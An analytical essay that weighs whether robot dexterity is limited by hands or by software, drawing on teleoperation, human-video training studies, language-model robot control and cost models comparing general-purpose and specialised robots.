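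A camera can also detect some of what a fingertip would feel. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that some companies put a camera on the robot's wrist, close to the fingers. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera records the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the software can estimate the force from that. Other designs put a camera inside a soft fingertip, where it films the pad changing shape.

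However, fingertip cameras miss some of the touch signal. Fabisch and colleagues give a top rate of 30 images a second for two well-known models, which is fast enough to properly capture vibrations of only up to 15 cycles per second. The receptors that help people use tools respond to vibrations from about 40 to over 500 cycles per second. One faster commercial touch sensor measures force in three dimensions up to 1,000 times a second and can detect when an object is about to slip.

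Price helps to explain why few robots use force or touch sensors. In Sacra's *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*, Xia puts a complete camera at about $12 and a sensor for force and twist at thousands of dollars. He thinks developers rely on cameras because they are cheap and easy to use, not because anyone has shown that they are enough. In *Vision-only manipulation is hitting a wall*, Duchaine (2026) argues that cameras are not enough. His laboratory's touch sensors could detect a slipping object with 92% accuracy in 2016. That figure shows that touch is informative, but not how well a camera would have done. Duchaine writes for Robotiq, which makes grippers.

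### Holson's humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 Holson, who works with Brooks at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of 15 household tasks that he thought would need better hands, touch or precision than robots then had. The rules required an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working on its own. The robot could have wheels and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. Brooks cited the tasks as examples of what a humanoid would have to master.

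Robots completed most of the tasks within about three months. The table shows who had done each one by the time Holson published a second set. "PI" stands for Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI models for controlling robots.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: PI |
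| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: PI | Turn a sock inside out: PI | Hang a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: PI | Make a peanut butter sandwich: PI | Use a key: PI, with an easier start |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: PI | Peel an orange: PI, but only with a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: PI | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper: PI | Wash a greasy pan: PI |

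Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15. That total probably includes the orange, which the company does not count because the rules forbade tools.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's robots, which had simple grippers and no force sensing, on average succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new training data. Holson had expected the spray bottle task to need a finger that moved independently, and the key and peanut butter tasks to need force sensing. The robots managed all three with their simple grippers and no force sensing.

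The clearest evidence that the difficulty lay in the software comes from a comparison with a weaker model. The company also trained a standard vision-language model to do the same tasks, without first training it on the company's large collection of robot data. That model never succeeded and got only 9% of the way through the tasks on average, while the better model succeeded about half the time.

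The gripper prevented two tasks because it was too wide to go inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a metal tool. Neither problem clearly requires five fingers. A narrower gripper might fit the sleeve, and peeling an orange requires something thin and hard, such as a fingernail.

The key task shows a subtler limitation. In Holson's version, someone drops the keys into one of the robot's hands, but the company's robot picked the key up from a table and turned it round with its grippers. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, the second set of challenges, lists the one-handed version as still unclaimed. Parallel jaws are bad at turning an object within a single grip, though a second gripper can often compensate.

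His new tasks rely more on speed and hand structure. They include hammering a nail, throwing a yo-yo and sorting five playing cards while hiding them from an opponent. Simple grippers may do much worse on these tasks.

A 52% success rate is far too low for most paid work. Holson told Scientific American that changing the table, the lighting or the sock might make the robot fail. He also said that each step towards more general skill seems to take about ten times as much data. The results still led him to revise his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

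Some newer systems are reportedly much more reliable. According to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026), the company Generalist says its model has reached "production-level success rates" on a broad range of physical skills. At 99% reliability, a robot packing 1,000 items a shift would still leave about ten failures for someone to deal with.

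These results weaken Brooks's claim that vision alone gives a robot too little information to learn dexterous tasks. They don't refute his broader claim about human-level dexterity, because Physical Intelligence trained its robots for each task and the robots still failed about half the time. Brooks told Scientific American in 2026 that people who see a robot do one thing well wrongly assume it has a person's general competence.

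### Have robot hands surpassed human ones?

Hindustan Times reported in 2026 that the best robot hands "match, or surpass" the dexterity of a human hand, but gave no measurement. In the same article, Ludovic Righetti says robot hands can be extremely dexterous but cannot match human hands for sensitivity. A person can easily find a single grain of sand by touch.

Other claims of this kind depend on what the developers chose to measure. EPFL's *Reversible, detachable robotic hand redefines dexterity* says that a hand made at the Swiss university surpasses the limits of human dexterity. The hand has two thumbs and works equally well on both sides. Popular Science's *This robot hand can detach from its arm and crawl around* reports that the hand can reproduce 33 human grasp types, hold up to three objects weighing about 2.3 kg in total, and crawl away from its arm to fetch things. No person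 can detach a hand and send it crawling, but this ability isn't evidence that the robot hand could do fine work such as threading a needle.

Another hand, the BioflexBot, extends and contracts 3.5 times more than a human hand, according to its developers' account in The Robot Report. This helps it reach into confined spaces, such as the inside of an aircraft engine. Its developers say it "exceeds human hand performance" in this respect, but reach is only one part of dexterity.

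The Chinese firm Agilink has shown a hand that does much finer work. New Atlas' *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* describes it splitting silk thread into strands, threading a needle and stitching, after training by a master embroiderer. The hand appears to be a model that returns to a position within about 0.2 mm, closes in roughly 0.3 seconds and can hold 3 kg steadily. That model's fingertips detect changes in shape of 0.08 mm. These specifications are impressive, but showing that the hand matches human dexterity would require comparing its success rates and times with people's on the same tasks.

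Liconti and colleagues make that kind of comparison in their benchmark, and the ORCA hand did worse than people on several tasks. But the ORCA is designed to be cheap, so a more expensive hand might score higher.

Boston Dynamics has decided against fully copying the human hand. Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* reports that an earlier Atlas robot had three fingers, the fewest the company's engineers thought could do very complex manipulation. The news site New Atlas says that team members working on the latest hand bound their ring and little fingers for a day and concluded that they could do without the little one. The latest hand has four digits and is meant for factory work with tools such as drills. The company argues that every extra finger adds cost and another part that can break.

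In an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Lee (2026), *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". According to the article, human-like hands that pack everything into a human-sized space are good only for research and demonstrations for now. Boston Dynamics has its own hand to promote, but its choice of a four-fingered design is still informative, because a humanoid maker has good reason to copy the human hand if that works best.

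### Letting a person drive the robot

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, has asked whether robots are limited by their bodies or by their control systems. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, can test this. If the person can do a job through the robot, its body is good enough for that job and the robot lacks only the software. For a fair test, the operator should have only the robot's own cameras and sensors, because someone standing beside the robot may see things that its cameras don't capture.

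Failure is harder to interpret. Liconti and colleagues compared two ways of tracking the operator's fingers, a glove and Apple's Vision Pro headset, using the same robot hand. Scores were consistently lower with the headset, mainly because its cameras often couldn't see all the fingers. A researcher with only the headset might have blamed the hand for low scores caused by poor tracking.

People operating robots with simple grippers have done many different tasks. Holson says that Physical Intelligence's robots learn from hundreds of demonstrations in which a person drives the robot through the task. People must therefore have been able to turn socks inside out, make sandwiches and use keys with those simple grippers before the software learned to. A robot Holson worked on in 2008 had one hand with 22 degrees of freedom and one large two-fingered gripper. He used the gripper for most tasks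 because the complex hand was so hard to control.

Prosthetic arms provide a related test, because the wearer's brain controls a simple mechanical hand with almost no delay. Fabisch and colleagues note that the winner of the arm-prosthesis race at the Cybathlon, a competition for assistive devices, used a body-powered hook.

Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robots with simple grippers could already have been chopping vegetables if they had been intelligent enough. His company sells robot intelligence, so he has an interest in calling it the bottleneck, but the demonstrations support him for the tasks they cover.

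### Why remote workers are still rare

Remotely operated robots are not common in warehouses and kitchens. If existing robot bodies were good enough, companies could hire people in low-wage countries to operate them, so the rarity of such work is a reasonable argument that the bodies are inadequate. But it can also be explained in several ways that don't involve the robots' hands.

Delay is one reason a remotely operated robot may drop objects. If a signal takes a fifth of a second to travel to the operator and back, an object that slips will fall about 20 cm before any correction arrives, even if the operator reacts instantly. The operator also usually can't feel the object start to slip.

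Both problems make the work slower, which raises its cost. If a remote operator takes s times as long as a worker on the spot, the cost of replacing one hour of that worker's labour is

cost = s × (operator's hourly wage + robot's hourly cost)

Suppose the operator earns $5 an hour and the robot costs about $8.30 an hour ($50,000 spread over 6,000 working hours). If a local worker costs $25 an hour, the robot saves money only if the operator takes less than about 1.9 times as long to do the same work. Work that the local worker does in an hour would cost $40 if the operator took three times as long. It would cost about $133 at ten times as long, the limit in Holson's contest, so a robot could easily pass the teleoperation test and still be too expensive for an employer to use.

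Teleoperation is more common where an hour of work is worth much more, as in surgery. Surgeons operate through remotely controlled instruments, many of which end in tiny jaws. They usually sit in the same room as the patient, so there is little delay. Hindustan Times describes a cheaper arrangement, in which workers in low-wage countries oversee small fleets of delivery robots. The robots drive themselves most of the time, so one person's wage covers several machines.

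The scarcity of people working through remotely operated robots is therefore good evidence that today's robots are too slow or expensive for most jobs when operated this way, but much weaker evidence that they need better hands. It would be more useful to measure how long practised operators take to do ordinary paid work through a simple gripper, and how much that time falls when they use a jointed hand or can feel what the robot touches.

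## Are human-shaped robots easier to train?

Physical Intelligence's simple grippers did far better once the company trained its model on a large collection of robot data, so the supply of such data matters a great deal for any robot. Supporters of humanoids argue that a robot built like a person might be able to learn directly from the enormous amount of existing video of people doing physical work.

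### The 100,000-year data gap

Chatbots learn from text that people had written for other reasons. A robot needs recordings that pair what its cameras saw with the commands that moved its motors, and hardly any existed until roboticists began to make them. They usually record by teleoperation, in which an operator controls the robot remotely and repeats the same task while a computer logs the movements of every joint.

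In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings. A rough calculation gives a similar reading time. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or about 11 trillion words, someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need roughly 85,000 years to finish.

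The table converts several collections into years of continuous playing or reading time. The figures come from Goldberg and from *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which compares human and robot training data.

| Collection | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Text and images behind a large vision-language model | 100,000 years |
| Videos on YouTube | 35,000 years |
| HumanNet, a collection of videos of human activity | 114 years |
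| Recordings from Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting machines | 22 years |
| All public robot datasets together | 2.3 years |
| Open X-Embodiment | 3 to 4 months |

Open X-Embodiment (2023) is small by these standards, but it began the current practice of sharing data between robots. It pooled 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot so that one model could learn from all of them, an approach called cross-embodiment learning.

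The size of the 100,000-year data gap is a poor guide to how long it will last. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg points out that eight hours of teleoperation yield only eight hours of data. But 30,000 robots each recording eight hours a day would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years. Nobody knows whether robots need that much data. Goldberg expects them to need more than chatbots do, because physical work is more complex, but many robot models start from a vision-language model that has already learned a lot from the internet.

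Simulation supplies some of the missing training data. Goldberg says it works well for walking and backflips but is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The data shortage is therefore worst for hands and grippers, and it affects a wheeled arm as much as a humanoid.

### The argument for copying people

Ali, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) write in *Humanoid World Models* that demonstrations are relatively easy to collect for humanoids because the robots can directly mimic human movements. They state this as background and do not test it. Figure and Tesla are counting on much the same idea and, according to Brooks, train their humanoids on video of people doing ordinary tasks.

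Video of people is plentiful, but any robot developer can use it. It gives humanoids an advantage only if they learn more from each hour of video than other robots do, because less is lost in converting human movement to the robot's body. *EgoDex* (2025), a dataset of first-person video with tracked hands, suggests otherwise. It proposes the human hand as a common format, in contrast to recordings that fit only one make of robot.

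Goldberg doubts that ordinary internet video will help much in training either kind of robot, because software cannot recover precise finger movements from a flat picture. Most recent projects use first-person video from a camera on the worker's head, which keeps the hands in view, but the estimates of hand movements are still noisy.

### How a video becomes a robot movement

Roboticists call the conversion retargeting. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from a project led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a version for arms and hands. The software first works out how the camera moved as the wearer's head turned, then estimates the position and orientation of 21 points on each hand, including the wrist.

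For the arm, the software keeps only the wrist's movement relative to its starting point:

ΔW(t) = W(0)⁻¹ × W(t)

Here W(t) is the position and orientation of the wrist at time t. The result does not depend on where in the room the person stood, and it can serve as a command for any robot arm whose wrist can follow it.

The fingers are harder because the robot's joints differ from a person's. The software searches for the joint angles that bring the robot's fingers closest to the human ones. A simple version of this search minimises

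Σ ‖ s × pᵢ − fᵢ(q) ‖²

where pᵢ is the position of point i on the human hand, measured from the wrist, and fᵢ(q) is where the matching point on the robot would be if its joints had the angles q. The factor s scales the person's hand to the size of the robot's. The search also rules out angles that the joints can't reach.

Scaling works less well for arms. If a person reaches 70 cm for a cup and the robot's arm is only 50 cm long, a scaled-down movement ends 20 cm short. The robot has to lean or roll forward to reach the cup, which the person in the video didn't do.

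Video also doesn't show how hard the person squeezed, which is part of the missing touch data that Brooks complains about. Zheng and colleagues made up for some of these differences with a small matched dataset, in which people and a robot did the same 344 tabletop tasks in front of similar cameras. It contained about 50 hours of human recordings and only 4 hours from the robot. The robot's recordings include no explicit force instructions, but they show which commands held an object.

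The last step is to train a policy, the program that turns camera images into movements. Zheng and colleagues trained theirs on 20,854 hours of human video, then on the matched set, and finally on up to 100 robot demonstrations of each task.

This method does not cover legs. A robot that copied a person's leg movements exactly would probably fall, because its weight is distributed differently. When the team tried its model on the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid, the model controlled the upper body while a separately trained policy handled balance and walking.

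Retargeting hand motion loses the most information when the robot has a gripper. It reduces the posture of five fingers to one number, the distance between the jaws, so any turning of an object between the fingertips is lost. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, did not try to extract that number from video, and their robots learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone.

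### Grippers learn from people too

Despite that loss, the robots in Kareer and colleagues' experiment at Physical Intelligence learned a good deal from people. The robots had two arms with grippers, and some had a moving base. The researchers started with a model that already had extensive robot training and added 14 hours of human recordings. These showed things the robot data lacked, such as an unfamiliar kitchen or new objects on a table.

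Success at tidying a spice rack in a new home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The most telling task was sorting eggs by colour, because the human video showed people doing this while the robot data showed only how to put eggs in cartons. The robot placed eggs more or less at random and got 57% right when trained on robot data alone, and adding the human video raised that to 78%.

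The human video helped only when the model had already learned from varied robot data, and it helped most when that data included other kinds of robot. It made no difference to a model with little or no robot training. In one comparison, the researchers replaced the human video with 7.45 hours of recordings from a different robot arm, the UR5. Both sources improved table clearing, but neither was as good as data from the robot itself. The human video seems to have been about as useful as the data from the other robot.

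Ma and colleagues compared human and robot data more directly. They trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of data from various robots, then trained both on the same 1,500 demonstrations from a two-armed robot. They converted the human hand movements into gripper commands, so this experiment also left out the fingers. They then measured each model's error in predicting the movements in robot recordings it had not been trained on.

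On familiar tasks, the two models had similar errors, 0.0067 after training on human video and 0.0071 after training on robot data. On 25 new tasks, the errors were 0.0204 and 0.0254, so the model trained on human video had about 20% less error. More robot data did not consistently improve performance on the new tasks.

The paper's abstract also mentions success rates 52.5% and 90% higher on a real robot, but those tests compared pretraining on human video with no such pretraining, not with pretraining on robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, does compare task success for the two sources. Human video led to higher success rates than robot data at every amount from 500 to 5,000 hours on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots.

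Ma and colleagues attribute the advantage to variety, because people work in more places with more objects and move faster. In the 100-hour version of the experiment, the human video contained about 45,000 separate movements, compared with 8,000 in the robot data. None of this depends on the robot looking like a person, so these results support using human video much more than they support humanoids.

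### What a human-like hand adds

Zheng and colleagues offer the best evidence for a human shape, though only for the hand. Their main robot was a wheeled humanoid with a 22-joint hand on each arm, and they kept its base and torso still. It attempted five dexterous tasks, such as separating one card from a deck, using tongs and drawing liquid into a syringe. The average task-completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours.

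The model's error in predicting human hand movements fell steadily as well, according to

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper's definition of D as hours of video can't be right, because the error would become negative above about 3,000 hours. If D is in thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 to about 0.015 over the tested range. Each doubling of the data then lowers the error by 0.002, so each further improvement of that size needs twice as much video as the last.

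To test whether the finger movements mattered, the team trained another version on wrist movements alone. This version did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. A robot with many finger joints can therefore benefit from video of human fingers in a way that a gripper could not.

But training on human video also helped a robot with much less human hands. The Unitree G1 has three fingers and seven joints per hand, and the training raised its success rate by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks, putting a pen in a bin and placing plates in a rack. These tasks were easier than the syringe task, so the two robots' gains are not comparable. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, treats two questions as open: how much of the benefit depends on the human-like hand, and whether the method would work as well for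 hands very unlike a person's.

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found less benefit for fingers. They kept the amount of robot training fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection lasting about 1,850 hours. They tested two types of model on recordings from a pair of robot hands and from a simulated humanoid. Errors in predicting wrist position fell by 10% to 20%, but errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not fall consistently. Success on the simulated humanoid's tasks rose only from about 39% to about 45%.

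The improvement was in wrist position, which a robot with a gripper can use just as well. Still, the study doesn't refute Zheng and colleagues, who had eleven times as much video and described the fingers by joint angles. When they tried fingertip positions, as Yuan and colleagues did, small errors often led to unstable grasps.

Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak result on fingers. Hand-tracking software may make errors as large as the movements it records, or human and robot hands may need different adjustments once they touch an object. A more human hand would help with the second problem but not the first. None of these studies ran the test needed to settle the matter, which is to train one model on the same video and test it on identical tasks with a gripper, a three-fingered hand and a five-fingered hand.

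### Robots that record while they work

Goldberg prefers another source of data, robots already in commercial use. Waymo's driverless taxis record every trip, and Ambi's machines record every parcel they sort. A company can use these recordings to improve its robots, then sell more of them and collect more data. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a stake in this approach.

Goldberg puts Ambi's collection at 200,000 hours, or about ten times all the public robot data, from machines that have sorted 100 million parcels. Ambi gathered it over four years, in which time fewer than six machines running continuously could have produced the same number of hours. The data also cost much less than teleoperation would have, because customers paid for the work. Human operators help only when something goes wrong, such as a dropped parcel, which happens a few times an hour.

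One advantage of task-optimised robots is that a company can make one reliable enough to sell before anyone has solved general dexterity. Goldberg argues that companies can then extend these robots' skills to related tasks. Ambi, for example, moved from sorting parcels to stacking them, which he calls a very different task.

It is less clear that a robot can learn to cook from data collected while handling parcels. Ma and colleagues found that adding more robot data from a limited range of settings did little to improve performance on unfamiliar tasks, and a parcel depot offers an even narrower range. Working fleets seem a good way to make robots reliable at a growing group of related jobs. Human video covers far more kinds of work but provides less information about what a particular robot should do.

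### A general model and an unfamiliar arm

In September 2026 it became plausible that a robot might need little training data of its own. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge through a cheap robot arm after five rounds of practice, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Astra specified positions for the arm directly, whereas earlier language models usually instructed a separate robot-control model. In one test, Astra put a block in a bowl in 95% of attempts, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Astra also briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of models built specially for robots.

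Astra must pause for seconds at a time to compute its next movement, which is too slow for most work, and it is far too large to run on board a robot. Its success still weakens the argument that humanoids are easier to train, because it controlled a simple arm without first needing a large set of recordings from that arm.

In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), a description of the robot's body partly replaced the training data normally needed. The researchers asked Astra to press a lift button with an XLeRobot, a low-cost robot with arms on a wheeled base. In simulation, giving Astra the robot's exact geometry and camera details cut the average time by 57.4%. Any manufacturer could supply these details for its robot, whatever the robot's shape.

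GPT-6 Astra had more trouble with more human-like bodies. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) found that Astra struggled to coordinate finger contacts when it controlled a jointed hand directly. With a simulated humanoid, it beat the comparison methods on 13 of 30 tasks but relied on existing controllers to move the whole body.

A test of nine language models on a simulated Unitree G1 in November 2026 found a similar weakness. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that all nine earned full marks for finding their way through a warehouse, with a separate controller keeping the robot upright. None put any laundry in the washing machine, and together they racked only five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing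 its fingers. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

These tests suggest that language models' extensive general knowledge of the human body hasn't yet made human-like hands easy for them to control. They don't show that a gripper would have managed the laundry, since nobody ran the same tasks with one.

Better control software may help robots of any shape. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. When the researchers let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The average AI processing cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72.

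## When is one general body cheaper than several specialised ones?

Even if better software helps robots of every shape, a buyer still has to choose a shape. A general body can do many tasks but usually does each one worse than a machine designed for it. Whether it is cheaper depends on how much worse it performs and how much idle machinery it replaces.

### Choosing a body by calculation

Liu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat robot design as a search for the best combination of a body and a controller, which is the software that turns sensor readings into movements. For a set of tasks, a simplified version of their formula is

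best body = the affordable body b with the highest value of Σᵢ wᵢ × P(b, i)

Here wᵢ is task i's share of the work, and P(b, i) is how well body b does task i with the best controller for that body. Each body needs its own controller because a good body would do badly with software written for another body.

Adding tasks favours a general body only if the new tasks make up enough of the work. Suppose a cart scores 1 at moving boxes and 0 at everything else, while a two-armed robot scores 0.6 at both moving boxes and stacking shelves. If moving boxes is the only task, the cart is better. If stacking shelves becomes half of the work, the cart's average drops to 0.5 and the two-armed robot is better. But if stacking shelves is only 20% of the work, the cart averages 0.8 and stays ahead.

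Computers usually design robot bodies with two nested searches. The outer search proposes a body, and the inner one trains a controller for it and scores the result. Training a new controller for every body is slow, so Sorokin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *On Designing a Learning Robot*, trained one controller on many versions of a mobile manipulator and used it to score up to 1,000 designs. The search could change only the lengths of seven parts, such as the torso and forearm. The best design improved success on simulated tasks by 15–20%, and it matched the performance of the human experts' design with a twenty-fifth of the training data. Lengths matter so much partly because an arm can block the robot's own camera.

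### What computers design

Researchers have evolved virtual bodies since the 1990s. Early programs assembled random creatures from blocks, simulated each one for a few seconds, and bred new creatures from the best. Some of these swam like water snakes, and others crawled like inchworms.

A later system, RoboGrammar, used parts that an engineer could build. It represents a robot as a network of components and uses a set of rules, the grammar, to exclude invalid combinations (Xu, Spielberg and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-Objective Graph Heuristic Search for Terrestrial Robot Design*). The program learns from each simulated robot which partly finished designs are worth completing. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RoboGrammar*, used it to design robots for single terrains and combinations of terrains. Ackerman (2020), in *Computer-aided creativity in robot design*, calls the robots "arthropod-inspired",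 after animals such as insects and spiders. Their resemblance to arthropods may come partly from the grammar, so it is weak evidence that insect-like bodies are best.

In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) tested what happens as the demands on a body widen. The bodies they evolved had a spherical head and cylindrical limbs, and otherwise only had to be symmetrical from left to right. Each evolutionary run tried about 4,000 bodies in one of three settings: flat ground, rough ground with hills, steps and rubble, or the same rough ground with a box to push to a target.

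The runs produced bodies with two, three and four legs, some with arms and some without. The bodies that had to push a box developed forward-reaching arms that worked like pincers. The team trained the ten best bodies from each setting from scratch on eight new tasks. The box-pushing bodies beat the flat-ground ones on seven of the eight, and the gap widened when the bodies had only a fifth as much training. This is good evidence that designing for varied conditions produces bodies that learn new tasks more easily, which would matter to a buyer who doesn't know what work a robot will do in three years. Four-legged bodies also did well, so the result isn't evidence for a human shape.

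Hands offer a closer comparison with the human body. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, evolved manipulators with up to five appendages and 25 joints. They ran separate searches for six tasks, such as picking up objects, pulling a cube out of a pipe and hanging from a bar, then built some of the winning designs. The best design for turning objects had two working fingers. It turned all 15 unfamiliar objects it was tested on, averaging about 13 turns a minute. A human-like hand, with software trained on a single cube, turned seven of them at about 5 turns a minute. Training the human-like hand on many objects made it worse.

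That comparison was uneven, because only the two-fingered design had been optimised for turning objects. But one of the six winning designs, and only one, had five appendages, and it came from the search for a body to hold a swinging hammer. This fits the idea that extra fingers help with tools made for people, although a single design is very little evidence.

Automated design can also improve a humanoid while keeping its general form. In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) found versions of a humanoid and a robot dog that outperformed the standard designs in simulation.

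Computer searches for effective robot bodies have produced some human features, such as two legs or reaching arms, but have not converged on the whole human body. However, these searches haven't properly tested the argument that a human-like body is useful because the world is built for people. Some included steps, but apart from the hammer they left out the door handles, ladders and tools that make up most of that argument, so they couldn't reward a body for being good at using them.

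### What a general body gives up

Guo and colleagues also evolved one manipulator for five of their six tasks, with a separate controller for each task, as in the formula above. The table compares simulation results for this manipulator with those for the specialists they had evolved for one task each.

| Task | General design | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a cube | More flips than the specialist | Fewer flips |
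| Hang from a bar | Nearly as long as the specialist | Almost always the full test |
| Keep hold of an object while a force pulls on it | A quarter of the test | Nearly the whole test |
| Hold a swinging hammer | Dropped it in 1 test in 5 | Dropped it in 1 test in 30 |
| Turn an object | A quarter of the specialist's speed | Full speed |

The loss from using a general body thus ranged from nothing to a fourfold drop in speed. Which design won also depended on how the scores were weighted. The design that first had the highest total score dropped the hammer in almost every test, so Guo and colleagues rescaled the scores, and a different body came first. They ran this search only once, and another run might have found a better compromise.

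Madabushi, Janwani and Tucker (2026), in *MOCHA*, found a similar pattern in the legs of a simulated cheetah. They chose a general design that could manage the widest range of trade-offs between running fast, standing tall and saving energy. It looked and performed much like the specialist for standing tall. The running specialist, which had short legs, was far better than the other designs at both running and saving energy. The best general body may therefore resemble one specialist and perform poorly at some of the other tasks.

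A buyer doesn't have to choose a single body, however. A fleet with the best body for each task can never score lower than one general body, because the general body is itself an option for every task. In symbols,

Σᵢ wᵢ × (highest P(b, i) for task i) ≥ highest value of Σᵢ wᵢ × P(b, i) for any one body

If the tasks are separate, so that no time is spent passing objects between machines, specialised robots always perform at least as well as a general one. The case for a general body therefore has to be that it costs less.

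### The cost of a unit of work

A general robot can save money because it has less idle time. The cost of one unit of work, such as packing one item, is

cost = (capital + upkeep + supervision) ÷ (hours used × work rate) + integration ÷ total work at the site

Capital is the purchase price divided by the robot's lifetime in years. Upkeep, supervision and hours used are also yearly figures, and the work rate is in units per hour. Integration is a one-off cost, so the formula spreads it over all the work the robot does before it leaves the site.

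Suppose a factory has several tasks, each involving 600 items a day, 300 days a year. It could buy a fast specialised machine for each task or one slower general robot that moves between them. All the numbers are invented.

| | Specialised machine | General robot |
|---|---|---|
| Price, spread over five years | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Upkeep per year | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| Supervision per year | $2,000 | $20,000 |
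| Integration for the site | None | $50,000 |
| Integration for each task | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Items per hour | 200 | 120 |
| Hours per day on each task | 3 | 5 |

The specialised machine works 900 hours a year. Its capital, upkeep and supervision cost $15,000 a year, or 8.3 cents an item, and integration adds 5.6 cents, for a total of 13.9 cents. The general robot costs 36.1 cents an item if it does only one task. But it can work 20 hours a day, which is enough for four tasks, and doing all four lowers its cost to 11.1 cents an item. Although it is slower and twice the price, it is then cheaper per item because it is rarely idle.

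Each specialised machine costs $25,000 a year once integration is included. The general robot costs $60,000 a year plus $5,000 for each task, so the two options cost the same when the number of tasks is

60,000 ÷ (25,000 − 5,000) = 3

| Tasks | Specialised machines only | General robots only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $65,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| 3 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| 4 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
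| 5 | $125,000 | $145,000 |
| 6 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The general robot loses its advantage at five tasks because the factory has to buy a second one, which is then idle most of the day. The cheapest option is one general robot for four of the tasks and a specialised machine for the fifth, which costs $105,000.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows how the break-even point of three tasks changes when one assumption halves or doubles and the rest stay the same. If the break-even point is a fraction, the general robot is cheaper from the next whole number of tasks.

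| Assumption | Break-even if halved | Break-even if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| General robot's price | 2.5 | 4 |
| General robot's supervision | 2.5 | 4 |
| General robot's integration for each task | 2.7 | 4 |
| Specialised machine's price | 4 | 2 |
| Specialised machine's integration | 4 | 2 |
| General robot's work rate | Never | 3 |

The work rate matters most because it determines how many tasks the general robot can do in a day. At 60 items an hour, it needs ten hours for each task and can do only two a day, so it never becomes cheaper than the specialised machines. To do so, it must handle at least 90 items an hour, or 45% of a specialised machine's speed. Guo and colleagues' general manipulator turned objects at only 25% of the specialist's speed, which would be much too slow here, although it matched or nearly matched the specialists at flipping and hanging.

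Doubling the work in each task has the same effect as halving the robot's speed, which is why large sites often suit specialised machines. If one task kept the specialised machine busy for 20 hours a day, its cost would fall to about 2 cents an item, compared with about 9 cents for a fully used general robot.

*Beyond the backflipping humanoid*, in The Business Times, argues for specialised robots in washrooms and ports that operate around the clock. Its writer objects that a humanoid pushing a mop makes the buyer pay for shoulders, hands and a balance system that mopping doesn't need. He works for Vertex Ventures, which invests in robots built for one line of work, so he has an interest in the conclusion. His argument is right for a floor that takes all day to clean, but weaker for a small office, where a floor-cleaning robot might work for 20 minutes and the owner also wants the bins emptied.

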